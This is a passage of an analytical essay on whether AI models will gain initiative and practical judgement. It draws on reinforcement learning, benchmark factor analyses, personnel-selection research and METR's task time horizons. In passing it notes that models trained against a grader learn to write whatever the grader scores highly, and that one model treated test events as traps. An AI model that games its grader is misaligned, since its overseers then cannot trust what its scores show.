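The technical half is the more serious challenge because it concerns how a machine becomes intelligent. Even if the best way to train a machine is to let it act, the finished machine can be more passive than it was in training. After it stopped competing, AlphaGo could have been used just to suggest moves to human players. The actions in Gwern's examples are also mostly modest, such as picking the next photo to learn from. A program that does this is pursuing an objective its designers gave it, so the technical half supports a role for agency in learning but gives very little support to the claim that general intelligence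 requires initiative.

Competition matters much more for useful work, since a firm may not care whether a slower product is possible. Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents. Drexler goes further, arguing that competition gives people little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI. By Amdahl's law, this is plausible when those decisions take up a small share of the total time. If a board spends one day choosing a project that takes a year, its decision adds less than half a percent to the time, so automating it would save almost no time. But if AI did the year's work in an hour, the board's day would be nearly all of the delay, and the firm would keep the board only if its choices were better than the machine's or if somebody had to answer for them.

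## The view that the traits come with greater capability and training

If training supplied agency and judgement anyway, it would matter much less in practice whether general intelligence includes them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected roughly that in 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that GPT-4 already had most of the raw capability for long projects and needed only "a few extra skills on top", such as making plans, searching over possible solutions and correcting errors. He thought a small amount of further training might be enough to teach these skills. On this view, persistence is a skill that models can learn through training.

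### How training could produce agency

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Much of that text records people at work, such as bug reports with the fixes that followed, or forum threads in which somebody tries several remedies before one works. Predicting the next message in such a thread takes some grasp of what a persistent person does after a failure.

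Other threads end with the person giving up, though, and a freshly pretrained model will continue either kind, depending on how the thread begins. It can produce persistent work but has no particular tendency to do so. Finished documents also leave out most of the effort behind them, such as the sums an analyst did twice for a board paper.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a task, some tools and an automatic check. For example, the task might be to fix a bug in a program, and the check might be a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The model makes many attempts. Those that pass earn a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in them.

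Training can strengthen checking and persistence without rewarding them directly. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The model will complete the job about 35 percent of the time. If it rereads its work and corrects half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its success rate rises to about 60 percent. Successful attempts are therefore more likely than failed ones to include rereading, so rewarding success strengthens the habit. Giving up becomes rarer because abandoned attempts get no reward, and planning becomes more common where it helps the model avoid approaches that can't succeed.

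The procedure can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes shows, so it helps to start from records of human work. Aschenbrenner compared this with the training of AlphaGo, which started from human games.

Some practical judgement could develop in the same way. If developers deduct a little reward for time spent, a model can learn when to stop polishing its work. Knowing when to ask a question is harder to teach, because the exercise has to include someone who answers. Otherwise, an attempt that pauses to ask the client about a missing deadline fails, and training pushes the model towards guessing.

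Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On its multi-step tasks, GPT-4 scored 5 percent after pretraining alone. The released version, which OpenAI had trained further, scored 20 percent, and later training, tools and scaffolds raised the score to nearly 40 percent. The underlying pretrained model stayed the same, so this improvement is what his view predicts. However, the last gain came from tools and scaffolds as well as training, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

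### Where the reward runs out

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, but only some kinds of work can be checked quickly and automatically. *A Bear Case*, a forecast written before GPT-5 was released, predicted that such training would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification".

Later results fit at least part of that prediction. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi also called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, where no program can reliably tell a good page from a dull one. People or another model can grade the pages, but then the model in training learns to write whatever the grader scores highly. Anthropic's Claude Fable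 5.2 shows a similar but smaller gap. It made large gains over the company's Opus 5.5 on some tests, but Zvi notes that it trails Opus 5.5 on two in which a judge grades a finished piece of work.

Practical judgement, like writing, is often harder to check automatically than a proof. For example, whether the analyst was right to correct the revenue figure and say so, instead of waiting for an answer, depends partly on what the client would have wanted, which isn't something a test suite includes.

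Slow feedback also makes training harder. A model can attempt many program repairs in a day because each one passes or fails within minutes, but a marketing plan may take six months to show results. Developers could try a hundred plans in parallel and still get only two rounds of learning a year, with one sales figure per plan to reward or penalise thousands of separate decisions.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names two gaps that make long projects harder still. One is hierarchical planning, or handling tasks within tasks. For example, making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. The other is continual learning. A model normally stops learning once deployed, so a mistake in the fifth month of a project doesn't improve its work in the sixth unless the scaffold saves notes.

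A simulation can compress months into hours, but the model may not treat it as real. Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, gives an AI agent a simulated vending business to run for a year. Zvi reports that Fable 5.2 did disappointingly on it, despite a large gain on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. It placed small orders, paid 40 percent more for its stock and struggled with memory. It also suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps. That suspicion was reasonable in a test, but a shop manager who treated every real complaint as a trick would soon lose customers. On this evidence, a more capable model does not improve at every kind of long job at once.

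Training a model to pursue goals that nobody set is hardest, because developers have nothing to score when a task has no goal. They could plant an error in last quarter's report without telling the model, then reward the attempts that found it. The model might learn to look out for problems in general, or only to hunt for planted errors. It could also learn to pester people with checks they don't need, unless the scoring counts unwelcome checks too. Companies already offer "proactive" agents, including Claude Duet, Muse and Dot, which Zvi mentions in *AI #191*. The label shows that companies see a demand for initiative, but finding out how much initiative the products have requires measuring it.

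### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner called removing a model's limitations "unhobbling". He compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes ago. He proposed that developers give the model the background a new employee picks up in the first month, let it think for much longer, and let it use a computer as a person does.

He measured thinking in tokens, the word fragments a model produces, and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions would be equivalent to months of work. With all three remedies in place, he expected a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a firm, message its colleagues and spend weeks completing a project on its own. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.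 He also acknowledged that unhobbling might stall, leaving only expert chatbots.

In this forecast, someone else still assigns the remote worker its projects, but an automated researcher would need some initiative, because choosing what to study is a large part of research.

By late November 2026, the three remedies had advanced unevenly. Models think for far longer than GPT-4 did, and the length of task they can complete has grown quickly. Zvi reports that on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scores 89 percent with partial credit but 55 percent under strict marking. Its trouble with memory on Vending-Bench suggests that models still struggle to learn what a new recruit picks up in the first month.

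Other predictions in the essay have held up well. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, who credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing enormous spending on AI infrastructure, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Witt's list does not include the drop-in remote worker. *How did Leopold do*, a March 2026 check that its poster largely delegated to Claude, found that his clearest miss was on revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the best figure at the time of the check was $60 billion. Revenue is a rough measure of useful work, but a better one than exam scores.

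Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) found that AI agents had made enormous progress in coding and research, but that their commercial rollout was lacklustre. One would expect roughly this if training works best where computers can check the results, though shoppers may also have other reasons not to want an agent to buy their groceries.

It is still uncertain whether the 2027 date will hold. Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year, but might not. Progress has been somewhat slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a separate scenario with a similar timetable. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, put actual progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later at about 75 percent. Aschenbrenner has become bolder. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, reports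 an investor letter in which he expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027. He runs a hedge fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in being believed.

Unhobbling also assumes that people can tell what is missing. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggested memory, continuous learning and possibly judgement and insight, but acknowledged that this was largely a guess. Developers can hardly design exercises for an ability that nobody can describe, although a broad enough range of exercises might produce it by accident.

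### One factor behind many benchmarks

If agency comes with greater capability, it should rise when other abilities do. In people, abilities tend to be correlated, so someone with a large vocabulary is usually also better than average at puzzles about shapes. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, and researchers have since applied the method to language models.

Factor analysis starts from the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such tendency to rise and fall together. The method is then used to find one or more unseen quantities, called factors, that could produce the whole pattern of correlations. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

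If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9 on a single factor and an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.8, the two should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance (the spread in that test's scores) that the factor accounts for. The factor therefore accounts for 81 percent of the variance in vocabulary and 64 percent in arithmetic, or about 73 percent on average. In real tests of people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

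In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) collected public scores for 3,862 models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Their twelve tests covered mathematics, reading, specialised knowledge and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

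One of the twelve tests covers common sense. In a sample question, a woman has a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath, and the model must pick what will most likely happen next. Scores on this test correlated at 0.79 to 0.86 with scores on the history and knowledge tests, but only at 0.37 to 0.61 with scores on the mathematics tests. Models that know more therefore also tend to answer more common-sense questions correctly, which supports the view that this kind of common sense comes with capability.

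The general factor may look stronger than it is, because all the tests were verbal and the models ranged in size from about 100 million adjustable numbers to more than 80 billion. Such a wide range can make scores correlate, just as reading skill and running speed would correlate among children aged four to fourteen because older children do better at both. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its general factor score. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has absorbed from its training text. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had earlier analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one.

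The research organisation Epoch AI has used newer and harder tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale and finds the values that best fit the known scores. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, it cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises such correlations.

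Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weight to tests in which an agent operates a computer, does office work or builds a factory in a video game, and negative weight to visual tests and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while GPT-5 scored lowest.

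The small second component is more relevant to agency than the large first one because it separates agentic tasks from some of the others. GPT-5 was a stronger model overall than the 2024 Claude models at the top of the list, but relative to its overall ability, it was weaker on agentic tasks. But Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, so this borderline component is weak evidence.

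Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but the scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all. Benchmark results would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and did not get exceptional mathematics along with it. Developers' heavy spending on training exercises for particular industries is further evidence for it. If the contingent explanation is right, training can still produce agency, but developers will have to pay to train each part of it, and initiative will come only if somebody works out how to train it.

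### Traits outside the tests

A factor summarises only the tests that went into it. A school might find that marks in physics, French and history rise together and still not know which pupils would start a club. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests all pose questions, and the agentic tests in Epoch AI's data assign a task. Neither set includes a score for initiative, so nobody can calculate how strongly initiative is related to either factor. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that Epoch AI's index measures a propensity to score well on benchmarks, which may give a distorted picture of capability.

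GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, matched Fable 5.2 on the index. Zvi tried it and judged in *AI #197* that it had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Opus 5.5. He is one user with his own habits, but the index could miss the problem he describes.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they are unlikely to have been trained on, to see whether the scores correlate with the general component. Initiative would be a good candidate. Testers could send several dozen models the client's email, leave last quarter's report in the same folder without mentioning it, and count how often each model opens the report and finds the swapped digits.

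## What cognitive tests predict about productive work in people

Psychologists have reasoning test scores and job performance records for the same people, but this kind of data is still missing for AI models. If reasoning ability accounted for most of people's productivity, a machine that reasoned well would be close to being a good worker. In the best-known estimate, from 1998, reasoning ability had a large role. The latest estimate is less than half as high, and psychologists disagree about how much of the drop is real.

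### How the estimate fell

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on ways of choosing employees. They estimated a correlation of 0.51 between job performance and general mental ability, which is roughly a person's overall score on a varied set of reasoning tests. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) claimed that this ability predicts performance within an occupation better than any other trait, and better than experience.

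The figure of 0.51 came from studies by the US Employment Service, which tested workers and asked their supervisors to rate them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, trace how Hunter reached it from a raw correlation of 0.28. He first corrected for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same workers often disagree, and random disagreement weakens the correlation between their ratings and anything else. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60. The standard correction is to divide by the square root of that number, which raises 0.28 to 0.36.

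His other correction was for range restriction, which is what the dispute is about. Suppose a firm ranks its applicants by test score and hires the top half. All its employees then have fairly good scores, and the small differences between them get lost among the other influences on their work. The test looks weak among these employees even if it did an excellent job of keeping out people who would have failed. To estimate the correlation among all the applicants, statisticians use this formula:

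> corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation among the employees, and U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If an employer hires strictly the top-scoring half of applicants, the employees' standard deviation is 0.60 times the applicants', so U is 1.67. Hunter used a U of about 1.5, which raises the correlation from 0.36 to about 0.5.

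Sackett and colleagues object that U can't have been so large, because employers had not used these test scores to hire the workers. If a firm hires by interview, the spread of test scores shrinks only to the extent that interviewers prefer people who would have scored well on the test. When the interview and the test correlate at 0.5, and the firm hires more than one applicant in ten, the standard deviation among those hired is at least 90 percent of that among applicants. A U of 1.5 would need a correlation of 0.80 or more, and the highest they could find between different hiring methods was about 0.50. They therefore dropped the correction. They pooled older and newer American studies with European ones and found a correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance.

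All of that data came from the twentieth century. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The raw correlation was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after correcting for unreliable ratings and, only in studies that had tested applicants before they started work, for range restriction.

### What the correlations mean for one person

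Someone whose reasoning score is one standard deviation above average has beaten about 84 percent of people on the test. Her expected job performance is above average too, but by only 0.51, 0.31 or 0.22 of a standard deviation, depending on which estimate is right. If test scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, this works out as follows:

| Correlation | Her expected place among 100 workers, counting from the bottom | Chance that she is better than average at the job | Expected extra output per year on a £40,000 salary |
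|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 69th | 72% | £8,160 |
| 0.31 | 62nd | 63% | £4,960 |
| 0.22 | 59th | 59% | £3,520 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psych*, a course outline of Schmidt and Hunter's paper. Under this rule, one standard deviation of output is worth at least 40 percent of the average salary for the job, or £16,000 here. Even at a correlation of 0.22, an employer who hires many people would gain a good deal from a cheap test. But a manager who predicted that a particular high scorer would be an above-average worker would be wrong about four times in ten.

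A correlation of 0.22 also means that test scores account for about 5 percent of the variance in performance. The remaining 95 percent includes the effects of the worker's training, tools, boss and luck, so it can't all be credited to initiative and judgement.

### The defenders' reply

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Sackett and colleagues inferred how much restriction was possible when they could have checked the data. The test's manual gives the standard deviation for every sample, and Hunter had compared those numbers with the standard deviation for the whole working population. The workers' scores were more closely bunched. Hiring is only one possible cause, because firms also dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones, and people drift towards jobs that suit them. Ones and Viswesvaran recommend corrected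 correlations that rise from 0.39 for unskilled jobs to 0.74 for professional and managerial ones. The raw correlations also rise, from 0.13 to 0.32, so reasoning ability seems to matter more in complex work whichever side is right about the corrections.

In a later exchange, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's side said it endorses such corrections when researchers have the information they need, so the disagreement is largely about whether the whole working population is the right comparison. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and concluded that using national norms does overcorrect. But their explanation for the decline makes it less damaging to the defenders. More people now go to university, and employers use degrees as a stand-in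 for ability, so applicants for any one job have become more alike.

On that account, reasoning may matter as much to the work as before, even though it distinguishes less well between today's applicants. An employer choosing among graduates needs the correlation among graduates, but the wider comparison is more relevant for a machine, because no university has screened the machine. The low modern correlation therefore doesn't show that a machine with poor reasoning could do the job.

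Defenders of the tests also question whether supervisors' ratings measure job performance well. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes cite military studies in which an observer watched people carry out real tasks. Cognitive tests predicted performance on those tasks with corrected correlations of 0.44 to 0.55. In another set of studies, which they corrected only for unreliable measurement, ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on performance but at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. The raw correlation between supervisors' ratings and scores on work simulations was only about 0.20, so the two can hardly be measuring the same thing. They also cite a study in which reasoning scores correlated at 0.27 with how accurately people fired a handgun at a stationary target, and it would be odd if reasoning mattered more for shooting than for a whole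 job.

Cucina and Hayes were criticising *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which had already argued that hands-on tests probably measure maximum performance, not typical performance. A soldier who has to mend a broken radio in front of an observer will probably do his best for half an hour. How well he works over a year also depends on how hard he tries when nobody is looking, and Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict that less well. Cucina and Hayes respond that the tests may not measure only maximum performance, since personality also predicted soldiers' technical proficiency, at about 0.26.

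Burnell and colleagues draw a closely matching distinction for AI systems, between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Giving the analyst a spreadsheet to correct would show how well she corrects spreadsheets, but her supervisor is more likely to know whether she would have opened last quarter's report. Supervisors also have favourites and miss a good deal, so a low correlation between test scores and their ratings is weak evidence that initiative explains what the tests don't predict.

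The argument continues. Several of the critics quoted here wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* together (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). But none of the published estimates is high enough to make a reasoning score a good predictor of an individual's productivity.

### What other traits add

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, careful and persistent, is the personality trait that psychologists have studied most as a predictor of job performance. Sackett and colleagues put the correlation between the two at 0.21, or 0.25 when the questionnaire asks how people behave at work instead of in general. This is about the same as the newest estimate for reasoning ability. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, predict performance best, with a correlation of 0.42. They probably measure a mixture of knowledge, reasoning and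 character, so we can't tell from them which trait predicts performance. Their correlations vary widely, mostly between 0.18 and 0.66.

Traits can overlap, so it is more useful to look at how much each one adds to the rest. Sackett and colleagues combined six measures: reasoning ability, conscientiousness, life history, a structured interview, an integrity test and a test of judgement in workplace situations. Together they had a correlation of 0.61 with performance. Giving reasoning ability no weight lowered this only to 0.56, whereas on the older estimates the correlation would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.46. But conscientiousness also got a weight near zero in the combination, perhaps because integrity tests measure much the same habits.

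Of the measures in this literature, the judgement tests come closest to measuring practical judgement. Each question describes a problem at work and offers several responses. Some versions ask what the applicant *should* do and others what she *would* do, but both correlate with performance at 0.26. They added nothing useful in the combination of six. However, because the questions supply both the problem and the possible responses, they can't easily measure whether someone would notice a problem for herself, as the analyst had to when two digits were the wrong way round.

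Sternberg defined intelligence as success in reaching one's goals. He and his colleagues argued that practical intelligence is a general ability separate from what reasoning tests measure, and that it predicts success at least as well. Their main evidence came from tests of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up in an occupation without being taught it. Linda Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, argued that this evidence does not hold up. It consisted of a few poorly documented studies in five occupations, and she accused them of reporting the results selectively. Even if the results were sound, know-how in five occupations would not show that there is a second *general* ability. Sternberg defended his research in a published reply. Gottfredson's criticism seems right about the general ability, but it leaves open whether know-how matters within each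 job. The correlation of 0.40 that Sackett and colleagues report between tests of job knowledge and job performance suggests that it does.

Economists usually look at earnings instead of ratings, and they call traits such as persistence, initiative and social skill non-cognitive skills. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, had unusually good data on these skills from Sweden, which used to require almost all young men to enlist for military service. Each man took a set of reasoning tests and then talked to a psychologist, who rated how well he would cope. The psychologists gave high marks to men who seemed responsible, independent, outgoing, persistent and emotionally stable, and who showed initiative.

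Low ratings from the psychologist predicted which men would be unemployed or earn very little decades later better than low test scores did. Reasoning scores were the stronger predictor among skilled workers and for earnings above the median. Perhaps the traits the psychologist rated get people into steady work, and reasoning ability then determines how far they rise. If machines resembled people in this respect, good reasoning would not make up for a lack of persistence or a sense of responsibility. But the psychologist's single rating combines several traits, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to initiative.

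Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that jobs with a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labour force between 1980 and 2012. Less social jobs that were heavy on mathematics shrank by 3.3 points. The wage premium for social skill was also much larger in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. Deming argues that workers produce more when each does what they are best at, and that social skill makes it easier to divide up the work. A machine that did a whole job alone would avoid some of the effort of coordinating with others, but not if the job consisted of dealing with clients.

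### Teaching initiative in Togo

All of these studies compare people who already differ in many ways. Persistent people may also have had better schools or richer parents. To find out whether initiative itself makes people more productive, researchers have to change it and measure the effect.

For *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa* (2017), Campos, Frese and colleagues randomly assigned the owners of 1,500 small businesses in Togo to three groups of 500. One group got a leading standard business course, which taught practices such as bookkeeping and marketing. Another got a course in personal initiative, which psychologists had designed to teach owners to start things without being told, look ahead for opportunities and problems, and keep going after setbacks. The third group got no training.

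The researchers surveyed the businesses four times over the next two years. Owners who had learned personal initiative made 30 percent higher profits than the untrained group. Those who took the standard course made 11 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The initiative course paid for itself within a year, and its graduates also introduced more new products.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a correlation. With 500 owners in each of the three groups, average reasoning ability should have been about the same in each, and a short course is unlikely to have raised it much. The owners therefore became more productive without becoming noticeably better at reasoning. Because a short course could teach initiative, it also seems to be at least partly a habit, which fits the idea that initiative is more a propensity than an ability.

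The course taught persistence along with initiative, so the trial can't separate initiative from what this report calls agency. Its subjects also worked for themselves, with no boss to tell them what to do. Employees do get instructions, so the effect could well be smaller among them. The effect also may not last everywhere. Ubfal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Soft-Skills Training for Entrepreneurs in Jamaica*, tested a related course on 945 entrepreneurs. Their businesses did better for a few months, mainly those run by men, but the gains had disappeared after a year.

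The Togo trial is still the best evidence here that initiative contributes to productive work beyond what reasoning contributes. It provides little evidence about whether initiative is part of intelligence, because skills that aren't part of intelligence can also raise earnings. A driving course, for example, might raise a courier's earnings.

### Why a score may mean something else for a machine

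A reasoning test is useful to an employer because it helps predict how well a person will do work that is not on the test. Whether it can also predict how well a machine will do such work depends on why the prediction works for people.

Cognitive tests predict job performance partly because a worker who reasons better makes fewer mistakes in reasoning, and the same should be true of a machine. Able people also learn their jobs faster. Cucina and Hayes cite a finding by Hunter that job knowledge was the best predictor of performance, and in his data job knowledge correlated with ability at 0.50. Current language models have an enormous amount of knowledge, but they get most of it from training rather than from doing the job. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on the Hendrycks battery, which indicates that it retained nothing new from its work. Employers' validation studies would not have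 included a person who had full marks in mathematics but could not form new memories, because that person would be in neurological care.

The rest of the reason is that useful traits tend to occur together in people. Suppose that one standard deviation of reasoning ability raises performance by 0.2 standard deviations, one of initiative raises it by 0.3, and the two traits correlate at 0.4. People one standard deviation above average in reasoning will then be 0.4 above average in initiative, so their performance will be 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.32, above average. If developers improved a machine's reasoning by the same amount without changing its initiative, its performance would rise by only 0.2.

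Nobody knows the true numbers. Sackett and colleagues report that ability correlates at only about 0.1 with scores on personality questionnaires. If the example used that figure, performance would be 0.23 above average, and the machine would lose very little. The correlation between initiative and reasoning may therefore explain only a small part of why reasoning tests predict performance.

Traits that every worker shares are a bigger problem. Almost any applicant for the analyst's job knows that board meetings have dates, remembers yesterday's instructions and would be embarrassed to send a client nonsense. Traits on which applicants hardly differ can't correlate with performance, however much the work depends on them. This is range restriction again, but so extreme that no formula can correct it, because there is no group of people without common sense to supply the missing variation. Common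 sense could therefore have a weight of nearly zero in studies of people even if a machine without it were useless.

The same difficulty affects the question of whether traits add or multiply. If they add, enough reasoning ability can make up for a lack of initiative, but if they multiply, a worker with no initiative produces nothing, however clever she is. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a study of 3,775 German pupils in which intelligence and conscientiousness each predicted grades independently, with no sign of multiplication. But even the least conscientious pupils presumably sat the exams, so a language model that does nothing until somebody types a request is far outside the range the study covered.

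Besides these doubts about prediction, there is a doubt about what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Researchers can't observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they have to work out what else should be true of people who have it, and then check. If a test measures reasoning, people with high scores should learn new material faster, do well on other reasoning tests, and be no better than anyone else at, say, recognising smells. Each prediction that comes true is a reason to trust the test.

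Inferring ability from a person's test score depends on background facts that aren't written into the test. Vocabulary, for example, is among the better indicators of general ability in people. Most people learn new words through conversation and reading, not by memorising a dictionary, so someone who knows many rare words has probably been good at working out meanings from context. A language model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may know a rare word because the word appeared ten thousand times in its training text, in which case a perfect vocabulary score is weak evidence that it learns quickly. The same problem arises when a puzzle and its answer appeared in the training text. The score is correct in both cases, but the usual inference from it is unsafe.

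Human tests still have some value for machines. A new puzzle that requires several steps of reasoning requires them of any solver, and a model that reliably solves such puzzles can do something useful. The high correlations among AI benchmarks also suggest that the scores reflect something broader than memorised answers. But those correlations are only between tests. The figures of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.22 relate people's test scores to their work, and we can't apply them to a machine's reasoning score.

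To get a figure for machines, researchers would have to give the same reasoning test to many models, put those models to work in real jobs, and compare their test scores with their job performance, as the US Employment Service did with people. They would also face Hunter's problem, because developers seldom release a model that does badly on reasoning tests. The released models would have similarly high scores, so the correlation between scores and job performance could be low even if reasoning mattered a great deal.

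## Why success at separate tasks need not amount to doing a job

Suppose researchers put many models to work, and the ones with excellent test scores rarely finished a job. That result alone wouldn't show that they lacked initiative or judgement. Small mistakes might have piled up over a long job. The parts the models could do might have been worth little without the parts they couldn't. Or the models might not have known things that anyone six months into the post would know. One could give any of these explanations without mentioning a missing trait, although they all involve initiative and judgement more than they first seem to.

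### Small mistakes over a long job

Small error rates compound over many steps. If a job has 20 steps, any one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 36 percent of its jobs, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 82 percent. The second agent completes more than twice as many jobs, but someone who checked only a handful of single steps might not be able to tell the two apart.

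METR, the organisation that tested GPT-4 on multi-step tasks, measures how success falls off with length. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly to do with software, and recorded or estimated how long each one takes a skilled person. They ran AI agents on the tasks and fitted this curve to each agent's results:

> S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

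- S(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, since the formula gives 1/2 when t equals h.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the agent may need only minutes. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, and the 80 percent horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent one.

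A time horizon is only as general as the tasks used to measure it. Epoch AI points out in *Where is my ten-minute AGI?* that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers in the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, whether it is the first minute of the task or the five-hundredth. Its success rate then halves over every stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive material does, and the 50 percent horizon is its half-life:

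> S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This formula has only one adjustable number, h, so it makes a prediction that the data can refute. To find the 80 percent horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

> 2^(−t/h) = 0.8
>
> t/h = −log₂(0.8) = 0.32

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon for any agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

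Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, is much further from the half-life model's predictions. METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Given the first figure, the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. Starting from the 27 minutes instead gives a half-life of 84 minutes, which predicts a success rate of only 9 percent on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, where the measured rate was 50 percent. No single failure rate fits both results, because Opus 4.5 failed too often at short tasks and too rarely at long ones.

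One model's figures shouldn't carry much weight, especially since METR (2026) had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its suite at the time, a number it has since raised to 31. But the original data depart from the half-life model in the same direction. Their 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, while the half-life model predicts a difference of about three times.

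Ord has since given up the single rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k:

> S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

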